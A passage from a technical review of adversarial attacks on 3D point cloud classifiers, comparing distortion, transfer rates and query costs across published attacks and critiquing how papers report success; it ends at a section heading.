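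Raising the cap to 0.45 increased 3D-Adv's success rate on DGCNN only from 1.4% to 1.5%. 3D-Adv searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so it stays far below the cap. Its average Hausdorff distance on PointNet was about 0.006. Attacks designed to transfer change the cloud much more, even under the same cap.

### Distortion at full success

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, compare attacks at the same success rate instead. The May 2026 revision compares an attack that sees only the predicted label with ten white-box attacks and one score-based attack, all listed at 100% success. The attacks are targeted and use 25 correctly classified ModelNet40 clouds from each of ten classes. The label-only attack makes about 2,400 queries per cloud on PointNet. The table shows part of the comparison, and its Hausdorff distances are squared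 and one-sided.

| Attack | Access | PointNet: Hausdorff | PointNet: Chamfer | PointNet: ℓ₂ | DGCNN: Hausdorff | DGCNN: Chamfer | DGCNN: ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | White-box | 0.1322 | 0.1329 | 0.74 | 0.1546 | 0.1421 | 0.78 |
| GeoA³ | White-box | 0.0175 | 0.0064 | 0.66 | 0.0402 | 0.0176 | 0.70 |
| 3D-Adv | White-box | 0.0105 | 0.0003 | 0.55 | 0.0475 | 0.0005 | 0.58 |
| SI-Adv | White-box | 0.0204 | 0.0002 | 0.76 | 0.0127 | 0.0006 | 1.11 |
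| CoSA | White-box | 0.0107 | 0.0017 | 0.68 | 0.0114 | 0.0019 | 0.70 |
| SI-Adv, query version | Scores | 0.0431 | 0.0003 | 0.94 | 0.0336 | 0.0004 | 0.91 |
| Liu and colleagues | Labels only | 0.0123 | 0.0011 | 0.81 | 0.0125 | 0.0024 | 0.76 |

In the label-only attack, the attacker has the least information. On PointNet, this attack has a smaller Hausdorff distance than eight of the ten white-box attacks, and a smaller Chamfer distance than eight of the ten. But by ℓ₂ distance, it beats only HiT-ADV.

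The ranking largely follows what each attack is designed to minimise. 3D-Adv minimises the ℓ₂ distance and has the lowest ℓ₂ distance on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. PGD keeps the perturbation within a budget but does not minimise it, and its Hausdorff and Chamfer distances are among the largest. Liu and colleagues use a loss that weights the Hausdorff distance at 2.0 and the ℓ₂ distance at 0.5, so a good Hausdorff result is expected.

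The rows seem to come from more than one experiment. For SI-Adv, the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances on PointNet and DGCNN match, after rounding, those that Huang and colleagues published for untargeted attacks with 99.8% and 99.9% success. The CoSA row for PointNet repeats the untargeted distortions in Tang and colleagues' paper, except that the ℓ₂ distance is ten times larger. The same Hausdorff and Chamfer figures for 3D-Adv appear in a table in *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack via Spectral-aware Admix* (Hu, Liu and Hu, 2024). Hu, Liu and Hu explain that their version of 3D-Adv adds points near the object and leaves the existing ones in place, which keeps the Chamfer distance low.

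Untargeted attacks usually need smaller changes than targeted ones. If the SI-Adv and CoSA rows are untargeted, targeted versions of those attacks would need larger changes than those listed, and the label-only attack compares better with them than the table suggests.

### Why more access can never hurt

None of this makes gradients worthless. A white-box attacker has a copy of the victim, and can query that copy while looking only at the label. Every hard-label attack is therefore open to a white-box attacker, as is every score-based attack. For any victim, cloud and distance, let d be the smallest distortion that any attack at a given level of access can achieve. Then

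d(white-box) ≤ d(score-based) ≤ d(hard-label)

because each attacker can choose from all the attacks of the next one and more besides. A white-box attacker can also train a surrogate, so d(white-box) is no larger than the best distortion from a transfer attack either.

On PointNet++, the label-only attack had the smallest average Hausdorff distance, 0.0209, compared with 0.0255 for the best white-box attack. A white-box attacker could also run the label-only attack and then use gradients to pull the farthest points in, so the smallest distance achievable with white-box access is at most 0.0209. The white-box attacks in the comparison were not tuned to reach that minimum.

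The inequality compares the best attacks at each level of access, so a particular gradient attack can still do worse than a particular query attack. On PointNet, for example, a query attack can also try moving points whose gradient is zero. Even when both attackers run the same attack, the white-box attacker has a practical advantage, because querying a private copy of the model takes only computing time and cannot alert the victim's owner.

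### One experiment, several answers

Several papers report the success rate of 3D-Adv when transferred from PointNet to DGCNN on ModelNet40. Tang and colleagues report 1.4%, Hu and colleagues report 3.8%, and Nampoothiry and colleagues report 6.8% in the Topo-ADV paper.

The last figure, along with the rest of its row, comes from *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced transfer attacks on point clouds. Nampoothiry and colleagues took it from a 2023 paper on another transfer attack, PF-Attack. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the 6.8% in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* from the same 2023 paper, so these later appearances add no independent evidence.

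*Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency* (2022), which introduced the AOF attack, found 4.2% for 3D-Adv.

| Measured by | Success | Cap | Clouds | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1.4% | 0.18 | ModelNet40 test set | Misclassified clouds; no exclusion stated |
| Hu and colleagues | 3.8% | Not stated | Random sample, size not stated | Only clouds classified correctly before the attack |
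| AOF paper | 4.2% | 0.18 | Whole test set | Only clouds classified correctly before the attack |
| Hamdi and colleagues | 6.8% | 0.18 | 250 clouds from ten classes | Every misclassification |

All four attacks were untargeted. The last two used the same main settings for 3D-Adv: 200 steps, two starting points, and a loss that rewards the attack until a wrong class's raw score leads by 30. They differ in which clouds they include and what they count.

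Sample size could account for some of the spread. In Hamdi and colleagues' test, 6.8% is 17 of 250 clouds, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%. Training may also matter, since each team attacked its own copy of DGCNN. Hamdi and colleagues report 93.7% accuracy for their copy, but Tang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues report no accuracy for theirs.

The attack itself may also have differed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, 3D-Adv fooled PointNet++ on only 78.5% of clouds even with full access, so their version was weaker than those that reach 100%. The original attack stops just past the boundary between classes, whereas a lead of 30 pushes the cloud well into the wrong class and should help it transfer. A smaller required lead could explain the 1.4%, but this is a guess because Tang and colleagues do not list their settings for 3D-Adv. *Transferable and Undefendable Point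 Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) reports similarly low rates for the same pair of models on two other datasets, 1.32% on ShapeNet Part and 1.36% on ModelNet10, counting only clouds that the victim had classified correctly.

In all of these figures, white-box success exceeds transfer success by at least 93 percentage points. The disagreement between them matters more for ranking weak attacks. In Hamdi and colleagues' test, KNN did slightly worse than 3D-Adv on DGCNN (6.0% against 6.8%), while in the AOF paper it did much better (10.7% against 4.2%). Tang and colleagues' 6.0% for KNN matches Hamdi and colleagues' figure, and their DGCNN results for several other attacks also match earlier papers to the decimal. If they reused those numbers, their DGCNN column mixes different ways of counting, and KNN's fourfold lead over 3D-Adv there may not be real.

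Pang and colleagues' results have the same problem. They took the 6.8% on DGCNN from another paper, but they also tested 3D-Adv themselves on six more recent classifiers, where its success rate was between 0% and 1.8%. The 0% was on PCT, where Tang and colleagues found 4.9%.

### The error floor

DGCNN makes mistakes without any attacker. If a paper counts every misclassified cloud as a success, those mistakes count too. Let e be the victim's error rate on unaltered clouds, and a the attack's success rate on clouds that the victim gets right. If the clouds it already gets wrong stay wrong, the reported rate is

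e + (1 − e) · a

An attack that does nothing scores e, the error floor. An attack that always works scores 100% with or without the floor, so the floor makes the gap look smaller by raising only its lower end.

The AOF paper objects that some of the errors counted in earlier work may have nothing to do with the attack. Point cloud classifiers are only about 90% accurate on the ModelNet40 test set, so they misclassify about 10% of the clouds even without an attack. Researchers who attack image classifiers can avoid this problem by choosing test images that the victim always classifies correctly.

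In Hamdi and colleagues' table, which counts the victim's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, the KNN attack scored 7.2% from DGCNN to PointNet, the same as PointNet's own error rate. 3D-Adv scored 9.2% for the same transfer, while the AOF paper, which leaves out those mistakes, reported 0.91%. Putting e = 7.2% and a = 0.91% into the formula gives 8.0%, so most of the tenfold difference comes from whether ordinary mistakes are counted.

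The 6.8% on DGCNN is likewise barely above that model's error rate of 6.3%. The comparison is approximate because the model's error rate on the 250 clouds could be somewhat higher or lower than 6.3%. Accuracy on 250 clouds can only change in steps of 0.4 percentage points, so the model's 93.7% accuracy must come from a larger set, presumably the full test set.

The formula also helps explain Tang and colleagues' 1.4% success rate. They define success as the share of adversarial clouds that the victim misclassifies, without mentioning clouds it misclassified before the attack. A DGCNN with ordinary accuracy would misclassify about 7% of the unaltered test set, so a rate of 1.4% makes sense only if they excluded those clouds or used unusually easy ones.

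#### Higher transfer rates on scanned objects

When adversarial examples made with the KNN attack on PointNet were transferred to DGCNN, the success rate was 6.0% on ModelNet40 and 49.3% on ScanObjectNN. Pang and colleagues saw a similar rise for other attacks and attributed it to victim models performing poorly on real scans. DGCNN's errors on unperturbed clouds are an obvious possible cause, because it misclassifies about 22% of them in the hardest version of ScanObjectNN.

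Ordinary mistakes cannot explain the whole rise. Even if they accounted for all 22 points, more than half of the 49.3% would remain. The results for PointMamba suggest that ordinary mistakes add little to the scores. PointMamba's ordinary error on these scans is about 11%, yet 3D-Adv scored only 1.2% against it, which would hardly be possible if ordinary mistakes counted. KNN scored 45.2% against PointMamba, up from 5.6% on ModelNet40. This rise is safer evidence than the rise on DGCNN, where the 6.0% may come from the 2019 paper.

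The medial-axis paper, which counts only clouds that the victim first classified correctly, found the same pattern. The AdvPC attack, computed on PointNet, fooled DGCNN on 5.2% of clouds from ModelNet10, 11.9% from ShapeNet Part and 26.3% from ScanObjectNN. The paper attributes this to classifiers having smaller margins on noisy, incomplete scans, so that a smaller perturbation is enough to change the label. This explanation fits the results for KNN better than those for 3D-Adv, which moves the points less and did no better against PointMamba on scans than on CAD models. A simple control would move the points at random by the same amount. If random noise also changed 40% of the victims' correct answers, the high rate would reflect fragile victims and not a transferable attack.

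#### Random point removal

Simple random sampling is a defence that deletes points at random before the victim classifies the cloud. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it raised 3D-Adv's success on DGCNN from 1.4% to 11.9%, although it should weaken an attack that depends on the exact positions of points.

The most likely reason is that DGCNN makes more mistakes on thinned clouds, even without an attack. Success rose for all seven attacks on all three transfer victims, which would be strange if the defence had improved the attacks. If removing points is enough to make DGCNN misclassify about a tenth of the clouds it would otherwise get right, that accounts for nearly all of the 11.9%. Tang and colleagues do not give the proper baseline, which is the error rate on unattacked clouds after the same removal.

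The floor again explains only part of the result. On PCT, random removal raised 3D-Adv's rate by 14 points, from 4.9% to 19.2%, but KNN's by 27, from 6.9% to 34.2%. KNN's larger changes apparently move many clouds close to a wrong label, and losing some points is then enough for them to be misclassified.

### Targeted and untargeted results

Tang and colleagues' transfer attacks were untargeted, so they succeeded if the classifier gave any of ModelNet40's 39 wrong labels, while Liu and colleagues' label-only attack had to produce a specific wrong label. Xiang and colleagues found with 3D-Adv that some target labels are much harder to reach than others.

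Transfer widens the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates, because a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim makes the same mistake as the surrogate. If the surrogate labels a chair as a toilet, the victim might label it as a sofa, so the attack would succeed as an untargeted attack but fail as a targeted one. *Improving transferability of 3D adversarial attacks with scale and shear transformations* (2022) raised untargeted transfer rates but describes the low transferability of targeted attacks as an unsolved problem.

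The error floor also differs between untargeted and targeted scores. The mistakes of a victim with a 6.3% error rate add up to 6.3 points to an untargeted score, but would add only 0.16 points to a targeted score if they were spread evenly over the 39 wrong classes.

Liu and colleagues' 100% targeted success rate can still be compared with untargeted rates, because a cloud classified as a chosen wrong class is also misclassified, so the result implies 100% untargeted success. Their distortions are not comparable with those of untargeted attacks, because an attacker free to take the nearest wrong class could usually have moved the points less.

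### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Every attacker should attack the same trained copy of the victim, or preferably the same set of copies from separate training runs, and start from the same clouds. The victim should classify all of those clouds correctly before the attack. For a transfer attack, the surrogate should too, since otherwise the attack may start from a cloud that the surrogate already misclassifies. The attacks also have to be all targeted or all untargeted, and targeted attacks have to use the same target classes.

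Comparisons should use one definition of distortion, with each attack tuned for that distance. A single cap on distortion is not enough, because 3D-Adv uses so little of it. A curve of success against measured distortion would show what a white-box attacker achieves with a tiny change and how much more distortion a transfer attacker needs. Hamdi and colleagues partly addressed this by averaging transfer success over caps from 0 to 0.75. 3D-Adv averaged 11.5% and KNN 8.9%, but the four victims' error rates without an attack averaged 7.6%, so most of both scores may be errors the victims would have made anyway. For attacks that query the victim, each curve also needs a fixed number of queries, because extra queries can make a smaller change sufficient.

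Testing the victim on unaltered clouds, and on clouds with random changes as large as the attack's, would separate the attack's effect from the victim's existing weaknesses. Both sets should pass through any defence applied to the adversarial clouds. The surrogate's training data should be the same in every transfer test, since sharing the victim's data helps the attacker.

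## Why a perturbation made on one model fails on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient and hopes that the victim will make the same mistake. A linear approximation shows when this works. Call the correct class's lead over the best wrong class the margin, and suppose each model's margin shrinks at a constant rate as the points move, fastest along that model's own gradient direction. Let θ be the angle between the two models' directions, and d the shortest distance to the victim's boundary. A change of length r along the surrogate's direction fools the victim only if

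r · cos θ > d

Suppose a point cloud is 0.3 away from the decision boundaries of both the surrogate and the victim, and the shortest directions to the two boundaries are separated by an angle θ with cos θ = 0.2. A change of just over 0.3 along the surrogate's direction fools the surrogate, but a change in that direction must be longer than 1.5 to fool the victim. If the two directions are at right angles or opposed, no change along the surrogate's direction fools the victim, however long it is.

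Each of the usual explanations for poor transfer concerns one factor in this product. The attack may stop as soon as it fools the surrogate, which keeps r small, or the effective directions may differ between the models, which keeps cos θ small. Overfitting would increase this difference, because an attack that takes many steps has more chances to fit quirks of the surrogate.

### Stopping at the surrogate's boundary

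Xiang and colleagues designed 3D-Adv to find the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which keeps r small. The resulting cloud lies just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the victim's boundary need not be in the same place.

When Tang and colleagues raised the perturbation cap from 0.18 to 0.45, 3D-Adv's success rate barely rose because the attack uses little of its budget. Attacks that use more of their budget gained more. For example, the success rate of CFG, the critical-feature attack by Pang and colleagues, rose from 39.3% to 49.3% on DGCNN and from 30.4% to 48.6% on PCT.

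Tang and colleagues also varied the weight of the distortion penalty in their own attack, CoSA. As the weight rose, transfer fell gradually on all three victims, while success on the surrogate hardly changed. This is better evidence than a comparison between different attacks, because only the penalty's weight changed. It also shows that success on the surrogate is a poor guide to whether a cloud will transfer.

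An attack can push the surrogate far into error and still fail on another model. The AOF paper's version of 3D-Adv was set to reach a lead of 30 but still rarely fooled DGCNN. The points may need to move only slightly further to produce a large lead on the surrogate, and they still follow the surrogate's gradient.

An attack can stop early and still transfer fairly often, as Topo-ADV shows. Nampoothiry and colleagues end each run once the misclassification is stable, and they set the margin in their loss to only 0.05. Raising the budget from 0.55 to 1.0 barely changed the resulting clouds. Under a cap of 0.18, Topo-ADV transferred from PointNet to DGCNN on 22.9% of clouds and from DGCNN to PointNet on 21.2%.

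The likely difference is that 3D-Adv also searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, while Topo-ADV does not. Topo-ADV's average Hausdorff distance on PointNet was 0.23, compared with about 0.006 for 3D-Adv in Tang and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because Nampoothiry and colleagues measured Topo-ADV's distance under the looser perturbation budget.

Their transfer results do not show whether changing the topology helps. AdvPC, which ignores topology, has almost the same rates in their comparison (22.4% and 19.6%), and they did not test transfer without the topological loss. They also do not say whether they excluded clouds that the victim already misclassified.

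### How much progress comes from larger changes

If attacks transfer poorly partly because their changes are small, later attacks may transfer better simply because they change the cloud more. The table combines two sets of results from Tang and colleagues, both using PointNet as the surrogate on ModelNet40. The transfer column shows the average success rate on DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba under the 0.18 cap. Tang and colleagues do not state the cap used for the distortion results.

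| Attack | Average transfer | Chamfer (× 10⁻³) | Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 2.5% | 0.041 | 0.609 |
| KNN | 6.2% | 0.461 | 2.132 |
| AdvPC | 22.6% | 0.889 | 0.710 |
| PF-Attack | 28.8% | 2.529 | 2.004 |
| AOF | 30.5% | 1.661 | 1.251 |
| CFG | 40.2% | 3.561 | 2.611 |
| CoSA | 55.5% | 1.749 | 1.074 |

Some of the DGCNN figures may come from earlier papers, but the order stays the same without them.

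The transfer rate rose from 2.5% with 3D-Adv to about 30% with AOF, but AOF's perturbations also have a Chamfer distance 40 times that of 3D-Adv's. A fair test would enlarge 3D-Adv's perturbations to the same size and measure how many transfer. Without that test, it is unclear how much of AOF's advantage comes from its method.

Perturbation size explains less of the later differences in transfer. PF-Attack has a Chamfer distance about 50% larger than AOF's but transfers slightly less well. CFG has more than twice AOF's Chamfer distance, and its transfer success rate is ten percentage points higher. CoSA's rate is 25 points higher than AOF's, with a Chamfer distance only 5% larger and a smaller Hausdorff distance.

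CoSA's advantage looks less clear when perturbations are measured by ℓ₂ distance, because CoSA's was 62% larger than AOF's. Points that slide along the surface towards each other's old positions can add a lot to the ℓ₂ distance but little to the Chamfer distance. However, CFG has an even larger ℓ₂ distance and transfers less well than CoSA, so size alone cannot explain CoSA's lead.

The size of the largest single point shift seems to matter least for transfer. KNN's Hausdorff distance is three times AdvPC's, yet KNN's perturbations transfer about a quarter as often. Moving a few points a long way may work well against one particular model, whereas AdvPC spreads its change more widely.

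### Agreement on where to push

Huang and colleagues compared which points PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet (which groups points along curves) are most sensitive to. For each model, they ranked the 1,024 points by SI-Adv's sensitivity score, the length of the gradient within the tangent plane, and kept the top 30%, about 307 points. On average, any two models shared 75.8% of their top points, compared with 30% expected by chance. Any three shared 40.3%, compared with 9% by chance.

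These two numbers cannot both be right if they measure shares of the same lists. Suppose model A shares 75.8% of its top points with B and 75.8% with C. These shares add up to 151.6%, so A must share at least 51.6% of its list with both. A later pair of figures, about 62% for two models and 34% for three, is lower but consistent. Both pairs are well above chance, so the basic finding that classifiers agree on the sensitive points looks sound.

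Huang and colleagues state that the raw gradients of different models overlap very little. They give no figure for this, but one of their experiments supports it indirectly. Adding the gradient of a DGCNN surrogate to a query attack reduced the number of queries needed on three other models by only 8% to 14%.

The two findings are compatible because the score keeps the length of the gradient and discards its direction. Take two points, p and q, and write their gradients within the tangent plane:

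| Model | Gradient at p | Gradient at q | Sensitivity of p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 and 1 |
| Victim A | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | 3 and 1 |
| Victim B | (−3, 0) | (0, −1) | 3 and 1 |

All three models rank point p above point q, with identical scores, but their directions differ. The surrogate's direction is at right angles to victim A's, so cos θ is zero and a small step along it has no effect on A. Victim B's direction is opposite to the surrogate's, so cos θ is −1 and the same step makes B more confident in the correct label. This is why Huang and colleagues' query attack, which uses the surrogate's ranking, tries each move both forwards and backwards.

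Different models are probably sensitive to the same parts of a shape because any classifier needs evidence from the parts that distinguish a chair from a table. But the direction in which a point should move to fool a network depends on the features that network has learned. None of these experiments measured the angle between two models' gradients, which would test this explanation most directly.

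### How much depends on architecture

The poor transfer does not seem to come only from differences in architecture, such as the fact that DGCNN compares each point with its neighbours and PointNet does not. Xiang and colleagues collected evidence for this in 2018. They made adversarial clouds on one PointNet and tested them on PointNet++, DGCNN and two more PointNets, one with different starting weights and one trained on randomly altered clouds.

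The attacks aimed for a chosen class, but the adversarial clouds rarely produced that class on another model, so the table counts any misclassification. The last two columns cover attacks that added three small groups of points or three miniature airplanes near the object.

| Victim | Points shifted | Points added individually | Three clusters added | Three airplanes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
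| PointNet++ | 3.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| DGCNN | 1.9% | 6.8% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| PointNet, altered training data | 3.0% | 4.0% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| PointNet, different starting weights | 5.5% | 7.4% | 48.3% | 39.2% |

When the attack shifted points, it fooled a second PointNet on only 5.5% of clouds, even though the two models differed only in their starting weights. Differences in architecture therefore can't be the only reason the attack fails to transfer. The result fits the boundary explanation, in which a minimal change moves a cloud just past the first model's decision boundary, so a small difference in the second model's boundary can leave the cloud correctly classified.

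Architecture seems to matter more when the change is large. Clusters transferred to the other PointNets on nearly half of the clouds, but to PointNet++ and DGCNN on at most 16.9%. In the linear approximation, r is large enough here for differences in cos θ to have a visible effect.

Another explanation is that any stray cluster can disrupt PointNet. A few distant points can supply many of its max-pooled features, even if the attacker used a different PointNet to place them. Testing clusters in random positions would have distinguished the two explanations, but Xiang and colleagues did not do this.

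Early work concluded that low transferability might be a property of 3D models and suggested building black-box defences on it. That now looks too optimistic, because more than half of the adversarial clouds that CoSA generates on PointNet also fool DGCNN. Much of the early failure to transfer therefore came from the attacks rather than the models.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

An iterative attack computes a new gradient at every step, so it can exploit small irregularities in the surrogate's loss that another model does not share. A one-step attack fools the surrogate less often, but its direction may work on more models.

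In 2019, Liu and colleagues compared one-step and ten-step attacks. On their 16-class subset, the one-step attack appeared to transfer between PointNet and PointNet++ two to three times as well as the ten-step attack. They attributed the difference to overfitting, following an earlier study of image classifiers.

The transfer rates are percentages of only those clouds that had already fooled the surrogate. The one-step attack produced far fewer such clouds, and these were presumably the easier ones. Multiplying each transfer rate by the attack's success rate on the surrogate gives the share of all attacked clouds that fooled both models. A "hardened" network is one that also trained on attacked clouds.

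| Surrogate and victim | One step, as reported | Ten steps, as reported | One step, all clouds | Ten steps, all clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet to PointNet++ | 30.6% | 14.7% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| PointNet++ to PointNet | 29.3% | 10.0% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| Hardened PointNet to PointNet | 62.0% | 36.0% | 4.5% | 13.4% |
| PointNet to hardened PointNet | 11.8% | 11.7% | 4.7% | 8.7% |

In the first two rows, the one-step attack's advantage almost disappears, and in the last two, the ten-step attack does better. The one-step attack also made larger changes, which may explain its small remaining advantage.

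An attack can take many steps and still work on other models. In recent tests by Tang and colleagues, CoSA ran for 2,000 steps and transferred better than the other attacks on most pairs of models. The tests did not include a one-step attack, so they do not repeat the 2019 comparison.

#### The momentum experiment

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, asked whether the low transfer rates came from the models or from a weak attack. They compared an ordinary iterative attack with a version that adds momentum. Instead of following only the current gradient, the momentum attack follows a running total:

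gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₜ / ‖∇ₜ‖

The attack uses a decay factor μ of 1, so earlier gradients never fade from the running sum. If two successive gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), their first coordinates add up and their second coordinates cancel. The sum should therefore favour directions that stay the same across steps over those that change with every step.

An ordinary iterative attack on PointNet produced point clouds that reduced DGCNN's accuracy only from 88.6% to 87.0%. When the attack used momentum, with the same Chamfer budget of 0.03, DGCNN's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 4.8%.

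This comparison does not establish that a simple change to the attack almost eliminates the transfer gap. The starting accuracies differ because Zhang and colleagues counted only clouds that had fooled the surrogate, and the two attacks succeeded on different clouds. They also do not report how much of the budget each attack used. In Huang and colleagues' white-box tests, momentum increased the Chamfer distance five to eight times under the same cap per coordinate.

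The momentum result is also hard to reconcile with later work. In Tang and colleagues' ModelNet40 tests, no attack fooled DGCNN on more than 58.6% of adversarial clouds made on another model. Momentum may help by averaging out quirks of the surrogate, or it may mostly produce larger changes to the cloud. Comparing the two attacks on the same clouds, at the same measured distortion, would show which explanation is right.

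### Why the direction of transfer matters

Perturbations may transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction. The table shows CoSA's success on ModelNet40 under the 0.18 cap.

| Surrogate | Victim: PointNet | Victim: DGCNN | Victim: PCT | Victim: PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | – | 55.1% | 48.8% | 62.7% |
| DGCNN | 39.7% | – | 45.7% | 73.4% |
| PCT | 35.5% | 58.6% | – | 74.3% |
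| PointMamba | 39.1% | 45.5% | 33.2% | – |
| Average | 38.1% | 53.1% | 42.6% | 70.1% |

Adversarial clouds made on PCT fooled PointMamba 74.3% of the time, but those made on PointMamba fooled PCT only 33.2% of the time. With CFG, the rates were 75.6% and 10.5%. A difference in gradient direction alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because the angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate.

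Some attacks may transfer better in one direction than the other because inputs lie farther from one model's decision boundary than from the other's. A change large enough to fool a robust surrogate may also cross a weaker victim's boundary. Liu and colleagues' results with a hardened PointNet fit this pattern. Of the clouds from a ten-step attack that fooled the hardened model, 36.0% also fooled the ordinary PointNet, while only 11.7% transferred in the opposite direction.

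PointNet's resistance to transferred perturbations does not fit the linear approximation. It was the most resistant victim on average with CoSA, CFG and AOF, on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. Yet it is easy to fool using its own gradients. *Less Is More* reports that SI-Adv's ℓ₂ change was 0.78 on PointNet and 1.35 on DGCNN, which suggests that PointNet's boundary is nearer. According to the linear approximation, a nearer boundary should make PointNet a relatively easy victim.

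PointNet's use of maxima may explain why perturbations made on other models fail on it. When a white-box attacker lowers the value of the point that supplies a maximum, another point takes over, and the next gradient shows which one. An attacker working on a different model has to move all the relevant points without this guidance. If so, PointNet would be vulnerable to attackers who can follow its gradients but fairly resistant to others. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other features of PointNet could also matter.

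Zhang and colleagues' results also limit how far one can generalise. Their momentum attack reduced PointNet's accuracy to 2.3% with PointNet++ as the surrogate and 9.1% with DGCNN. PointNet was not especially resistant in these tests, and DGCNN was the weakest surrogate, although it works reasonably well for CoSA.

PointMamba was the easiest model to fool on ModelNet40. This may be because it orders the points, and a small movement can change a point's place in the sequence. Slight reordering is apparently not enough, though, since 3D-Adv, which makes very small movements, fooled PointMamba with only 1.3% of the clouds perturbed to attack PointNet. On ScanObjectNN, CoSA fooled PCT more often than PointMamba, with average success rates of 77.4% and 67.9%.

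The dataset also affects which surrogates work. With CFG, clouds made on PointMamba fooled DGCNN 12.5% of the time on ModelNet40 but 61.7% of the time on ScanObjectNN. An attacker therefore cannot choose the best surrogate by architecture alone.

#### Transfer between images and point clouds

Zhang and colleagues found an even stronger asymmetry on handwritten digits, where they turned each pixel of an image into a point with its brightness as the third coordinate. Attacks on an image network barely affected PointNet, whose accuracy stayed at 98.9% or above. Attacks on PointNet, converted back into images, reduced the image network's accuracy from 99.1% to 60.8%.

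Converting the points to an image makes this result difficult to interpret. Several moved points can land on the same pixel, and pixels without a point become black. Zhang and colleagues note that the resulting images look unnatural, so the conversion as well as the attack may have contributed to the image network's errors.

Xiang and colleagues tested only the transfer from an image network to PointNet. A strong attack reduced the image network's accuracy to 12.0%. As a control, they converted the images to pure black and white before classification, which restored the network's accuracy to 75.4%. PointNet reached 94.1% on points sampled from those images. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from removing the grey noise rather than from switching to PointNet.

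### 3D vision-language models

Some newer systems describe a point cloud in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu and Cheung, 2026) tests two of them, PointLLM and GPT4Point, using only white-box gradient attacks. It leaves transfer and other black-box attacks to future work, so its results do not show whether perturbations transfer any better between these models than between classifiers.

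Liu and Cheung found it much harder to make a model give a chosen wrong answer than to make it give any wrong answer. They disturbed the features that the language model receives, which made PointLLM name a wrong category for 85.4% of ModelNet40 objects and GPT4Point for 92.9%. When they aimed for a particular category, the success rates fell to 14.1% and 17.9%.

Removing the limit on distortion barely helped. In a separate attack on the models' output text, moving the points without limit produced the chosen category 16.0% of the time on PointLLM and 20.2% on GPT4Point. Directly changing the encoder's output features raised these rates to 48.9% and 67.6%. Liu and Cheung conclude that the main obstacle is the encoder, which maps point positions to features so irregularly that the attacker struggles to reach a chosen target.

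A targeted transfer attack would have to overcome this obstacle without the victim's gradients. It might still benefit from components the models share, such as the Point-BERT encoder used by both PointLLM and GPT4Point. A natural next experiment would be to test point clouds perturbed on one of these models against the other.

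## Attacks that query for confidence scores

An attacker who sees only the victim's confidence scores can still measure its gradient, one coordinate at a time. The standard method is the central difference:

∂J/∂pᵢ ≈ ( J(P + h·eᵢ) − J(P − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here J is a loss that the attacker computes from the scores, such as the negative logarithm of the true class's confidence. The term h·eᵢ shifts only coordinate i, by a small distance h. Each coordinate takes two queries. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and an attack with fifty steps, like SI-Adv's white-box version, would take 307,200. A white-box attacker gets each gradient from a single backward pass.

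Queries can also cost money. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) noted that Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries to its image recognition service. At that price, attacking one point cloud with 307,200 queries would cost about $460.

### Estimating the gradient from random directions

The attacker can save queries by measuring the slope of the loss along a few random directions that move all the points at once. Let d be the number of coordinates and g the true gradient. The attacker draws B directions u₁, …, u_B, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, measures the slope g · u along each, and averages:

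ĝ = (1/B) Σ_b (g · u_b) u_b

To see how close ĝ comes to g, choose axes so that g has length 1 and points along the first axis. The first entry of ĝ is then an average of B squared normal numbers, which is close to 1. Each of the other d − 1 entries is an average of B products of two independent normal numbers, with mean 0 and variance 1/B. Together, these sideways entries have a squared length of about d/B. The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g is therefore about

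1 / √(1 + d/B) = √( B / (B + d) )

The table applies this to a cloud with 3,072 coordinates, at two queries per direction.

| Random directions | Queries | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 600 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 0.71 |

With 300 directions, a short step along the estimate raises the loss by about 30% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, but the estimate takes about a tenth as many queries. The attacker makes up the difference with a longer step, which adds distortion. Each step uses new directions, so the errors perpendicular to the true gradient partly cancel over successive steps. With 3,072 directions, the attacker would do better to measure each coordinate separately, because random directions overlap and make some of the measurements redundant.

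*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* tested NES and SPSA, which probe random directions, on a PointNet trained on attacked clouds. Each method could make 2,000 queries per cloud, about a third of the number needed to estimate one full gradient, and could move each coordinate by at most 0.05. NES reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 67.1%, and SPSA to 69.2%. A 200-step white-box attack reduced it to 24.3%. With the same number of queries as NES and SPSA, an evolutionary attack that saw only the predicted labels reduced accuracy to 53.4%, so access to scores does not help much if the attacker uses the queries poorly. All of these methods would presumably fool an ordinary PointNet more easily.

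### Why max pooling wastes queries

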